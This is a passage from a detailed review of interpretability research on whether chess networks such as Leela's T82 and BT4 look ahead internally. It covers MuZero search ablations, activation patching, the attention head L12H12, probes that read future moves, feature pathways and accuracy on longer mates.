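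Switching off search does not change a network's parameters, so a Leela network contains the same amount of look-ahead whether it plays alone or with MCTS. Among networks trained with search, the substitution effect therefore predicts a difference between those that play with search and those that play without it only if developers selected them for different kinds of play.

### Where Leela's training data came from

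T82 learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. Monroe and colleagues describe a similar procedure for a 191-million-parameter network with the same size and layout as BT4, which appears to be a version of it. They trained it on a fixed collection of self-play games from a smaller transformer, which had about 100 million parameters and searched 600 nodes per move. A node is a position in the search tree, so each move took roughly 600 evaluations. They kept only the games played after the smaller network had stopped improving noticeably.

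The larger network therefore never guided the search that produced its training data. It was trained by distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce in one pass what a slower procedure computed, and it ended up stronger than the network that had played the games. Because its own play did not influence its training data, the substitution effect could have affected it only through people's choices about which networks to build and keep, including the one that played the games.

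In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues also found that transformers trained on the searches of convolutional networks became virtually as strong as those trained on the searches of other transformers. The combined strength of the teacher's network and search mattered far more than the type of network. This suggests that the student does not need a teacher network of its own type, and that any look-ahead in the student could have developed from the search results alone. But similar strength does not prove that the students choose moves in the same way.

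### Removing search from MuZero

The clearest measurements comparing search during training with search during play come from experiments on MuZero. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes and tested them on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, three tasks of controlling simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, and Go on a small 9-by-9 board. They scaled the scores for each task so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

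| Version | Search for training targets | Search to choose moves in training | Search in play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One move deep | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One move deep | Full | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Full | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full | Full | Full | 100 |

Using the full search in training, both to set targets and to choose moves, raised the median score by almost 44 points, and using it in play as well added about 10 more. The search supplied better targets, and its better moves led to more informative positions. The targets were essential in *Sokoban*, where the version that used full search only to choose its training moves scored 0 and the version that used it only for targets scored 69.

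Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the median. In Go, the version with search only in training scored 55.5. It won 40 percent of its games against Pachi, a Go program that plays at the level of a strong amateur, compared with 72 percent for the full MuZero. On a task that involved swinging up a double pendulum, removing search from play lowered the score to 33. On the other six tasks, the score fell by at most about 12 points. Go is the closest of the eight tasks to chess, so the high median is a poor guide to how much a chess network would lose without search.

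These versions correspond to some of the four cases. Learn+Data has search only in training, the full MuZero has it in both training and play, and One-Step comes close to having it in neither, although its targets still come from a search one move deep. No version had search only in play. The teaching effect would produce the improvement from One-Step to Learn+Data, but so could better heuristics, and Hamrick and colleagues can't distinguish the two because they measured scores, not what the networks computed. Learn+Data and the full MuZero have the same training, so comparing them measures only how much search during play still improves scores after training, not the substitution effect.

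Shallow searches were enough to supply useful targets. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two moves during training, the resulting policy networks still played reasonably well in Go and *Sokoban*, although deeper trees gave better results in both. One likely reason is that each round of training builds on the last. Once a policy network has learned from the results of a two-move search, the next search starts from better predictions and values, so it reflects consequences further ahead.

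### When the search depends on the network

MuZero's learned model of the game limits what the network can learn from search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared this model with the real environment in two simple control tasks, *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, and in the Atari game *Breakout*. The model's predictions were accurate over a few steps but worsened over longer sequences. They were also worse for actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose, since its training data contained few examples of them. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that MuZero learned later. A search that uses such a model may find an improvement without rating it as one.

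He and colleagues then replaced the policy network's priors with equal probabilities for every action. To isolate the model's contribution, they also evaluated positions by random play within the model instead of using the value network. The search failed completely in *Lunar Lander* and *Breakout* but worked to some extent in *Cart Pole*. With the usual priors, and still using random play, it improved on the policy network in *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, though by much less than a search in the real environment did, and it did not beat the policy network in *Breakout*. The ordinary MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training in all three environments, so some of the benefit probably comes from the value network.

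The priors therefore save time and also keep the search among actions that the model predicts well. This resembles the row of the extended toy model in which a better network makes external search more effective, which raises the best amount of learned optimization. AlphaZero and Leela avoid model errors because they search with the exact rules, but their value networks can still be wrong about positions that rarely occur in training, and this may be enough to cause the same problem. When Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero a perfect simulator but replaced MCTS with a search that ignored the policy network, its performance collapsed. In *Sokoban*, trying every action once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network.

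## Evidence that Leela's policy network represents future moves

The scores in the MuZero experiments could not distinguish look-ahead from better heuristics. Jenner and colleagues instead studied the computation inside T82's policy network as it chooses a move in a single forward pass, without MCTS.

Leela's networks normally receive several earlier board positions along with the current one. These rarely made much difference to T82's output, but occasionally changed it a lot for no clear reason, and the experiments required artificial positions that have no history. Jenner and colleagues therefore first trained T82 a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, on puzzles and in games between the two.

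### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not expect to find look-ahead in every position, since even people play many moves without calculating. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, which had to be at least three moves long. They filtered the puzzles using a much weaker convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters.

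| Condition for keeping a puzzle | Reason |
|---|---|
| The weak network gives none of the solver's moves more than 10 percent | Simple patterns are probably not enough to solve it |
| T82 gives each of the solver's moves at least 50 percent | Researchers know which line to look for in the activations |
| The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50 percent | The third move does not depend on a choice between several good replies |

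About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 percent) passed. The first condition removed most of the others. Before Jenner and colleagues added it, their results were noisy and the effects often small, probably because pattern matching could solve many of the puzzles. The second condition excludes puzzles that T82 fails. T82 may well look ahead in those too, but along a wrong line, and there are many possible wrong lines to check.

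Selecting puzzles in this way is not circular, because the conditions depend only on the outputs of the two networks and guarantee nothing about T82's activations. Jenner and colleagues also did not adjust the thresholds to improve later results. But the figures below describe the positions where look-ahead is most likely. In a comment on the forum post presenting the work, Jenner wrote that the same mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. A single network that looks ahead in some positions would still refute the strong reading of the 2019 prediction, but the results cannot show how much of Leela's playing strength comes from looking ahead.

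### Activation patching

The first experiment used activation patching, a method for finding out which activations a network's output depends on. The researchers run the network on a position and on a "corrupted" version with a small change. They then run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace one square's activations with those from the corrupted run and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the winning move becomes less likely, the replaced activations held information that differs between the two positions and that the network's choice of move depends on.

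The method reveals little if the two positions differ so much that almost every square matters, so Jenner and colleagues wanted a change that ruins the winning move for a reason that is easy to miss. For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that pushed T82's probability for the winning move below 10 percent but lowered the move's log-odds in the weak network by no more than 0.2. It also discarded changes that clearly improved the solver's position, since these often just make some other move even better. It then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

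In the puzzle introduced earlier, White's knight goes to g6, a pawn takes it, and the white rook gives checkmate on h4. The corrupted version changes the square h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. Any piece there blocks the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice no longer works.

Patching this puzzle one square and one layer at a time shows where the network needs the information about h6. In the early layers, only h6 has a large effect, because the two inputs differ nowhere else. In the last layers, g6 has the largest effect, because T82 scores each move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues expected both results from the architecture. In the middle layers, however, h4 has the largest effect. The current move does not involve h4, which matters only because the rook will land there two moves later.

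The pattern also held on average across the 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10 (the layers run from 0 to 14), patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding this square, the first move's landing square and the altered square. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50 percent to 37 percent. This is a demanding comparison because it compares one square, chosen in advance, with whichever of the 61 had the largest effect in each puzzle.

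The opponent's move showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse. They are also unsure why the network stores so much more information on the square where a piece lands than on the square it leaves.

The effects behind these averages also vary widely between puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often reducing a move's probability from 50 or 60 percent to about 10, but that some puzzles show no effect. He and his colleagues examined several of these and could explain each one, though he conceded that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers". He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics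 often find the right move anyway, so damaging the look-ahead makes no difference. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a puzzle without an effect no longer counts as evidence against it.

### The attention head L12H12

Information from h4 has to reach g6 by layer 12 to affect the choice of the knight move. Attention heads move this information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights, and each entry sets how much information one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of T82's 360 heads one at a time, and patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

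In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 entries was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In the example, this is the entry from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", because information about a later move reaches the square of an earlier one. This pattern also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters up to about layer 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

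To test this, they set only that entry to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so it is hard to see why this one would matter so much unless the third move affects the choice of the first.

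Still, in most puzzles the cut causes a drop of less than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, or the network may work without it. L12H12 may also be specialized for one type of tactic. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original 900,000. This usually happens because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The selection therefore favored sacrifices, perhaps because they are especially difficult for the weak network.

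Jenner and colleagues analyzed the remaining 17 percent separately. Most results were weaker but had the same pattern. The result for L12H12 reversed, with the single entry mattering less than the other 4,095 together. They also considered whether the head instead sends information to the second move's square, which is the same as the first move's square in most puzzles. In puzzles where the two squares differ, cutting the connection to the second move's square had even less effect than cutting the connection to the first's.

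*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) divided the puzzles more finely. Among lines of three moves, L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third on another. When all three squares differed, or when only the second and third moves shared a square, patching any single head had little effect. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. This head therefore looks like one component that helps with certain captures, particularly those that lead to mate, rather than a general look-ahead mechanism. If T82 looks ahead in quieter positions, it probably uses many heads together, which patching them one by one would not reveal.

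### Heads that follow the pieces' moves

L12H12 passes on a result about the third move, which must be computed before it reaches that head. Jenner and colleagues found a likely source in heads whose attention follows the rules of movement for one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, each square takes in information mainly from the squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention tables in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left these out, because very few of their puzzles start with a king move, pawns move and capture in different ways that seem to involve different heads, and the network probably handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

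If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, except to the square the piece comes from. They did this only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the move. The network could then still represent the move but would have trouble computing its consequences. In the example, this would mean cutting every connection out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4, where the rook starts. They ran the test only on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that the move had further consequences to compute.

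The log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. For a rook, blocking a square removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in all, so it is a far larger intervention than removing a single entry. Blocking the same square in the heads for other types of piece had little effect, and so did blocking a random square in the matching heads. General damage to the network would not explain why the effect depends on both the square and the type of piece.

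These heads surely also have simpler uses, such as finding what the rooks already attack. But a rook is on h4 only in a future position, and the network's choice of a knight move depends on heads that track what a rook could do from there.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The interventions show that T82 needs information stored on the third move's landing square. They do not show that this information identifies the move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some fact from a network's activations. They gave it the same form as the calculation of attention weights in L12H12. It receives the landing square of the first move, t₁, and gives each square y on the board a score for being the landing square of the third:

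score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a particular layer, and h_t₁ is the corresponding list for the first move's landing square. The learned matrices U and V each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two short lists entry by entry and adding the results, and c is a learned constant. The probe is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in either list of activations if the other stays fixed. It converts the scores into probabilities the same way the policy network does for moves. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece will start from.

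Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30 percent. Accuracy for the landing square of the third move, which Leela's networks are not trained to predict, mostly rose from layer to layer and reached 92 percent after layer 12. Accuracy was 15 percent with a copy of T82 with random parameters, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

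*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a similar result from a replication. The replication used the same criteria, which yielded 23,601 solved puzzles, and its probe reached 90 percent. It also found look-ahead in puzzles where the network's final output is wrong.

The high accuracy depends partly on the selection, since the probe could not succeed if the third move were unpredictable. The comparison with a random network has a more serious weakness. It shows that the probe cannot work out the third move from a scrambled version of the board, but a trained network would represent many facts about the current position, such as which squares the rooks attack and which squares next to the king are unguarded. A probe could combine these facts into a good guess about the third move even if the network never did. Jenner told Filan that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried" about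 any claim regarding the network's mechanism.

A more direct experiment would change the representation the probe reads and check whether the network's move changes. If researchers could replace the representation of the rook's mate with that of another third move, T82 should choose a first move that prepares the new one. Jenner and colleagues have no such result. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often made the network play worse, but so did random changes to them. The case for look-ahead therefore rests on agreement between separate experiments. The probe shows that information about the third move is present, and the interventions show that the network depends on activations at the same square in the middle layers.

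### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

Under the forum post by Jenner and colleagues, one commenter argued that all of these results would also appear in a network that only recognizes patterns, if the patterns span several moves. In the same puzzle, such a network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It might then learn from further examples that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. This network would also need information about h4, so damaging that information would ruin its choice of move.

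The commenter distinguishes look-ahead from pattern recognition by how the network obtains the information. A network that looks ahead plays through the moves it predicts and assesses the final position. If no training game had contained a defense like the bishop's, a network that relies on patterns would miss it, but one that looks ahead would still find it.

Jenner replied that the two are ends of a continuum. A network could learn the bishop's defense for these exact squares, for all rook checks along the h-file, for all checkmates by a rook, or for any attack that a piece can block, including attacks on a queen. With each step, the pattern becomes more like an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that its attention heads are evidence of mechanisms shared across a wide range of positions.

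The commenter proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, but leave one type of combination out of the checkmate examples only. The network would still learn to predict the right moves for that type. If it looked ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and detect the mate, but a network that relied on patterns could not, because it would never have seen that pattern labeled as mate. The commenter expected the network to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed if the omitted type was narrow, but was unsure about broader types, such as all back-rank mates. The experiment remained hypothetical, and Cruz, writing later, also could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

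The piece-movement heads are the best evidence against the view that the network only stores a large collection of separate patterns. The same rook heads matter across many puzzles, at whichever square the rook will reach, so the network seems to reuse one calculation instead of storing a rule for each arrangement of pieces. This does not show that it could handle combinations unlike any in its training data, but learned look-ahead, as defined earlier, does not require that. If a network represents the rook's arrival on h4 and rejects the sacrifice when something blocks the check, it is using a future move to choose the present one, even if it can do this only for familiar kinds of tactics. Still, the results do not prove that the network has a general procedure for calculating any line in any position.

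### Which readings of the prediction the evidence affects

The strong reading of the 2019 prediction implies that a network trained to work with MCTS, as T82 was, should contain no learned look-ahead. The patching results meet the standard set earlier for a counterexample, because the choice of the current move depends much more on the activations at a future move's square than on those elsewhere. The strong reading is therefore very probably false, unless look-ahead is required to generalize far beyond familiar tactics.

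The finding also holds for the value network, and the 2019 argument applies better to that network than to the policy network. In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions but measured the predicted probability of winning instead of the probability of the right move. The results were similar, as expected, since the two networks share layers. L12H12 was about as important as before, and one other head, in the last layer, had a large effect only on the value.

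These findings do not rule out Byrnes's suspicion that AlphaGo's network contains no planner. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles with one clearly best line and did not test whether T82 compares that line with others. They point out that a network could follow a single promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining where that leads. Cruz later tested longer lines and positions with two good continuations, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of parallel reasoning in Leela. Byrnes's other reason for the suspicion was doubt about what residual convolutional networks can compute, which experiments on a transformer do not address.

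This evidence does not address the weak reading, that a network trained for use with external search learns less look-ahead than it otherwise would. The average drop of 1.88 is large compared with 0.55 for other squares in the same network, but nobody knows how large it would have been if T82 had been trained without MCTS. The result also does not establish the teaching effect, because looking ahead would help a network trained on any record of strong play, not just one trained to match visit counts.

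One candidate for the comparison that the weak reading requires is a DeepMind transformer that plays without search and is about as strong as T82 on puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead. However, its training targets came from Stockfish, which also searches.

Maia-3, a transformer that treats each square as a token, is further removed from computer search because it imitates human players. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn while varying the playing strength it was set to imitate. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were in deeper layers. This shift did not grow with the look-ahead a puzzle required, at least among checkmates in one, two and three moves. But the experiment measured only the depth at which heads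 affect a move. Litman did not patch the squares of future moves or train probes to predict them, so Maia-3 may look ahead as much as T82 or not at all. Even if it looks ahead less, MCTS might not be the reason, because Maia-3 has only 8 layers and is trained to predict human mistakes as well as good moves.

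## How far ahead the network looks and whether it compares lines

Cruz extended the experiments of Jenner and colleagues to the seventh move of a line and to positions with two good continuations. Lin and colleagues instead traced the computation behind each of BT4's two preferred moves.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz studied the same adjusted version of T82 and reused the earlier puzzles for lines of three and five moves. Long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz used a looser filter to select 2,200 with seven moves. The solver makes four of those seven moves, so a line that ends in checkmate on the seventh is a mate in four.

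In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square made the correct first move noticeably less likely. Patching the seventh move's square had a small but measurable effect in most types. The probes also became less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they were only slightly more accurate than probes of a network with random parameters. Cruz concludes that T82 processes information up to seven moves ahead and that seven is near its limit. The evidence is fairly good for the fifth move but weak for the seventh.

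How much a later move matters depends on where the pieces land. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, numbering the landing squares in the order they are first reached. In the puzzle with the rook on h4, the knight lands on g6, a pawn takes it there, and the rook lands on a different square, so the label is 112. The table shows Cruz's results for three consecutive moves, the first and third of which are the solver's.

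| Landing squares of the three moves | Three-move label | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply lands where the solver just moved, and the next move lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three differ | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The solver's next move lands where the reply did | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

This ordering holds for the third and fifth moves and roughly for the seventh, so T82 seems to reuse a mechanism at different points in a line rather than using separate rules for each distance.

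The attention heads support this to some extent. L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's. It also carries information there directly from the fifth move's square and, to a small extent, from the seventh's. In some puzzles it passes information from the fifth move's square to the third's. A second head, L12H17, links the third move's square to the first's in several types of five-move puzzle, mostly where the line does not end in mate. L13H3 does similar work but matters less. In some types, such as 12334, L12H12 does not follow the pattern, and in some others no single head matters much. Even the largest average effect of patching one head in three-move puzzles, for L12H12 in the 112 type, was 0.73, which would lower a probability from 50 percent to 33 percent.

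The role of the opponent's moves is unclear. Probes could find the squares of the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's, so T82 represents them in some form. Yet patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, unless one of the solver's own moves landed there too. A search through a game tree depends on the opponent's best reply at every other step, so this is an important gap in the evidence that T82 performs such a search.

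### Positions with two good continuations

To test whether T82 represents more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which the network gives two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each. For each first move, T82 also had to assign a probability of at least 70 percent to the second and third moves that followed. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded checkmates, which T82 seems to process differently. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

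For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, which is unsurprising because the two first moves compete for probability. More informatively, patching the landing square of B's *third* move often did the same, and the reverse held for A's third move.

If A and B have nearly all the probability between them, the log-odds of A are roughly the difference between the two moves' scores h, which the policy network converts into probabilities:

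ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) ≈ h(A) − h(B)

Anything that lowers B's score therefore raises A's log-odds by the same amount. The patching result shows that each move's score depends on a later move in its own line. T82 could produce this result without comparing the lines before the last step, when converting the scores into probabilities compares them all automatically. L12H12 fits this account, since it carried information from the third move to the first within each line but little between the lines.

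The effects were small, and the results for individual types of puzzle come from as few as 36 positions. In many puzzles T82 also clearly preferred one line, which Cruz thinks may explain some of the small effects. The database contained no positions of the required type, so Cruz composed a few with two different mates in two. In these positions L12H12 did connect squares from different lines, but T82 sometimes chose neither mate.

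Jenner told Filan about a related test that he and his colleagues tried on a few puzzles but never published. White could begin a mating sequence with either of two moves. Interfering with one of them left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum. A player with two winning moves needs only one of them, so a procedure that compares lines should behave this way. The group did not find an easy way to collect many such puzzles automatically, so the result is still anecdotal.

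### How BT4 computes its top two moves

Lin and colleagues broke BT4's computation into features without choosing squares in advance. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable fact, such as "an enemy knight stands here". Every layer of BT4 has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part, which processes each square separately. For each of these 30 parts, Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement layer, which approximates the part's output using only a few features at a time. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any one square.

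Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded to the same thing. The MLP features averaged 4.15 out of 5 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's individual neurons. The replacements account for more than 60 percent of the variation in each part's output, but in some layers they miss a good deal.

From these features, Lin and colleagues construct a "reasoning pathway" for a candidate move. They subtract one active feature's contribution from the network's activations, let the remaining layers run, and record how much the move's probability changes. They do this for every active feature and keep the most influential ones. They then remove each of these in turn and link it to any later one that changes by more than 10 percent.

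One of their examples has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as the puzzle Jenner and colleagues used. The pathway for the knight move contains a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack, and a feature in the last layer passes this information to g6. The kind of look-ahead found in T82 thus also appears in BT4, and the method that found it there did not single out the future move's square beforehand.

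In a broader test, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves and calculated their overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features per 100, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident: top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Uncertain: top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
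| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same move's pathway by 67.1 percent on average, and features in the other move's pathway by 1.8 percent. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning across candidate moves.

The separation is real, but part of it follows from BT4's design. Like T82, BT4 scores a move from the activations on its starting and landing squares, and Lin and colleagues found that the influence of features concentrates on those two squares in deeper layers. Two moves with different squares would therefore have mostly separate features even if the network never looked ahead. In confident positions, the second move also has a probability below 10 percent. Lin and colleagues mainly build pathways for moves above 25 percent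 because the others are more affected by noise. The 1.63 percent may therefore partly reflect poorly measured pathways. The averages also do not distinguish features that represent future moves from features that represent the current board. They are good evidence that BT4 evaluates moves in parallel, but not that it follows each move into the future.

### A missed mate on h7

Lin and colleagues examined one position in detail. White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can capture a pawn on h7 with immediate checkmate. BT4 assigned this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent for a queen capture on d7. Several interventions changed the probability of the mate.

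| Intervention | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links from d3 to h7 in three features for bishop control | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "covered by an enemy rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Leave the pawn there but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6% |

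The pathway for the mate correctly includes the bishop's support and the fact that a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. The pawn on g2 does not affect whether the move is mate, yet its presence lowers the move's probability by more than 60 percentage points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of defensive considerations, since the pawn protects the white queen and shields the king. Their direct tests support only a small part of that explanation. Suppressing a feature associated with queen exchanges, which tends to be more active when the queen is protected, raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 points.

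A program that tried every legal move and checked whether the game had ended would never miss this mate. BT4's score for the move seems to combine many considerations, some of them irrelevant, and a proven win does not override the others. BT4 finds nearly all mates in one, but this exception shows that it does not reliably search even one move deep.

### Accuracy on longer mates

Testing a network on mates of different lengths gives a measure of depth without access to its activations. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on 20,000 Lichess positions for each length from one to four moves, and on 5,000 labeled as mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues retested the same unmodified network, using the same collection for the first four lengths and 4,465 puzzles in which the mate takes exactly five moves for the fifth. They counted a puzzle as solved only if BT4's top choice kept the mate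 at every turn.

| Mate in | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75% |

The two groups probably scored the puzzles differently, which would explain the gap for mates in five. The last column roughly estimates the difficulty of the first move alone by dividing each of the second group's results by the one above it. After the right first move, a mate in five, for example, becomes a mate in four, and the estimate assumes that this is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four.

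BT4's accuracy declines steadily as the mates get longer, whereas a procedure that calculated everything to a fixed depth would more likely produce a sharp drop. BT4 still solves more than half of the mates in five, which end on the ninth move of the line, two moves beyond the furthest point at which Cruz found any effect in T82. BT4 is a stronger network and may look further ahead, but it does not have to calculate the whole line. It gets a new forward pass at every turn, and it can favor a first move that gives check or opens the king's position long before the mate is within reach. Accuracy on mates therefore overstates how far the network looks ahead.

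### What fifteen layers can compute

A transformer can do much computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes this limit for language models. Language models can get around it by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but Leela's networks can't do this within a move.

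*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states formally that a single pass through a transformer of fixed depth belongs to TC⁰, the class of computations that circuits with a constant number of layers and a reasonable number of simple gates can perform. The theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit, but a chess position always has 64 squares. A shallow circuit could in principle store the best move for every position, so the theorem alone does not rule out anything in chess.

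Practical limits are more informative. Miłosz and colleagues count 197,281 possible continuations of four moves from the starting position. Each layer of BT4 passes on 65,536 numbers, 1,024 for each square, which is less than one number per continuation, so any search inside the network must be highly selective. It also cannot adapt its choices as MCTS does, by basing each of hundreds of simulations on the results of earlier ones. In T82, L12H12 passes on the result about the third move in layer 12. The two remaining layers can compare that result with others, but they leave little room to start exploring another line if the first one fails.

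Small transformers trained on simpler tasks show how a network can look far ahead within such limits. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a network that finds paths through trees. It starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. For longer paths, it works on several sections in parallel and joins them at the end, and beyond a certain depth it relies on simple heuristics. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) identified a related algorithm in which the network merges sets of points it has found to be connected. Joining two sections of equal length doubles the distance covered, so a few layers can cover a long path.

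Both tasks are easier than chess in one respect, because the input already lists every point and connection. A chess network would have to work out the future positions itself. Transformers can also carry out an MCTS-style tree search if they are allowed to write down each step. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that 12 layers are enough to make the same choice of which path to explore next as several standard search rules. But the network in that proof runs repeatedly, with the record of its earlier choices as input each time, whereas Leela's policy network would have to fit the whole search into one pass.

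### Parallel evaluation or tree search

Internal search means working out where several first moves lead and preferring the one whose line ends better. Cruz's puzzles with two good lines provide moderate evidence that the network works out where several moves lead. When T82 gives two moves similar scores, each score depends on a later move in that move's own line. The evidence that the network prefers the move whose line ends better is weaker. Its final step always favors the highest score, but nobody has shown that the scores measure how well the lines end. Each score could equally be a sum of many clues, one of which is that a strong follow-up exists.

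Jenner told Filan that his group could not tell which of two algorithms the network uses. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a first move that prepares it, much as the path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues works backward from its goal. Or it might find good follow-ups to several possible first moves and use those follow-ups to evaluate the first moves. Only the second algorithm compares lines in the required sense. In a position with two attractive follow-ups, the first algorithm could still produce Cruz's results by running twice in parallel.

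A tree search would also consider several replies by the opponent, evaluate the positions at the ends of the branches, and pass the results back toward the first move. No experiment on T82 or BT4 has found this combination. The weak coupling between pathways does not rule it out, because a minimax search can analyze each first move separately and compare the results only at the end. The branching among the opponent's replies would then have to occur within each pathway.

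That suggests a decisive test. A player needs only one good move, but it has to work against every reply. Suppose a sacrifice wins against both of Black's defenses, and each defense requires a different follow-up. If the network searches a tree, damaging its representation of either follow-up should make it rate the sacrifice as bad. If Black has one defense and White has two winning follow-ups, damaging its representation of one follow-up should change little. Jenner's unpublished test showed something like this second pattern, though for a choice between first moves. The first pattern is still untested, largely because researchers have preferred puzzles with one obvious reply.

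Researchers would also need to find the network's evaluation at the end of each line. If the network compares lines, gradually lowering the preferred line's evaluation should make it switch to another first move when that evaluation falls below the other line's, and this should happen in many kinds of positions. The strongest evidence would be a reconstruction of the algorithm itself, like the one in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, with a count of how often the network uses it. If the pathways of rejected moves contained future moves only when the candidate moves were nearly tied, the network would be looking ahead mainly along lines it already favors.

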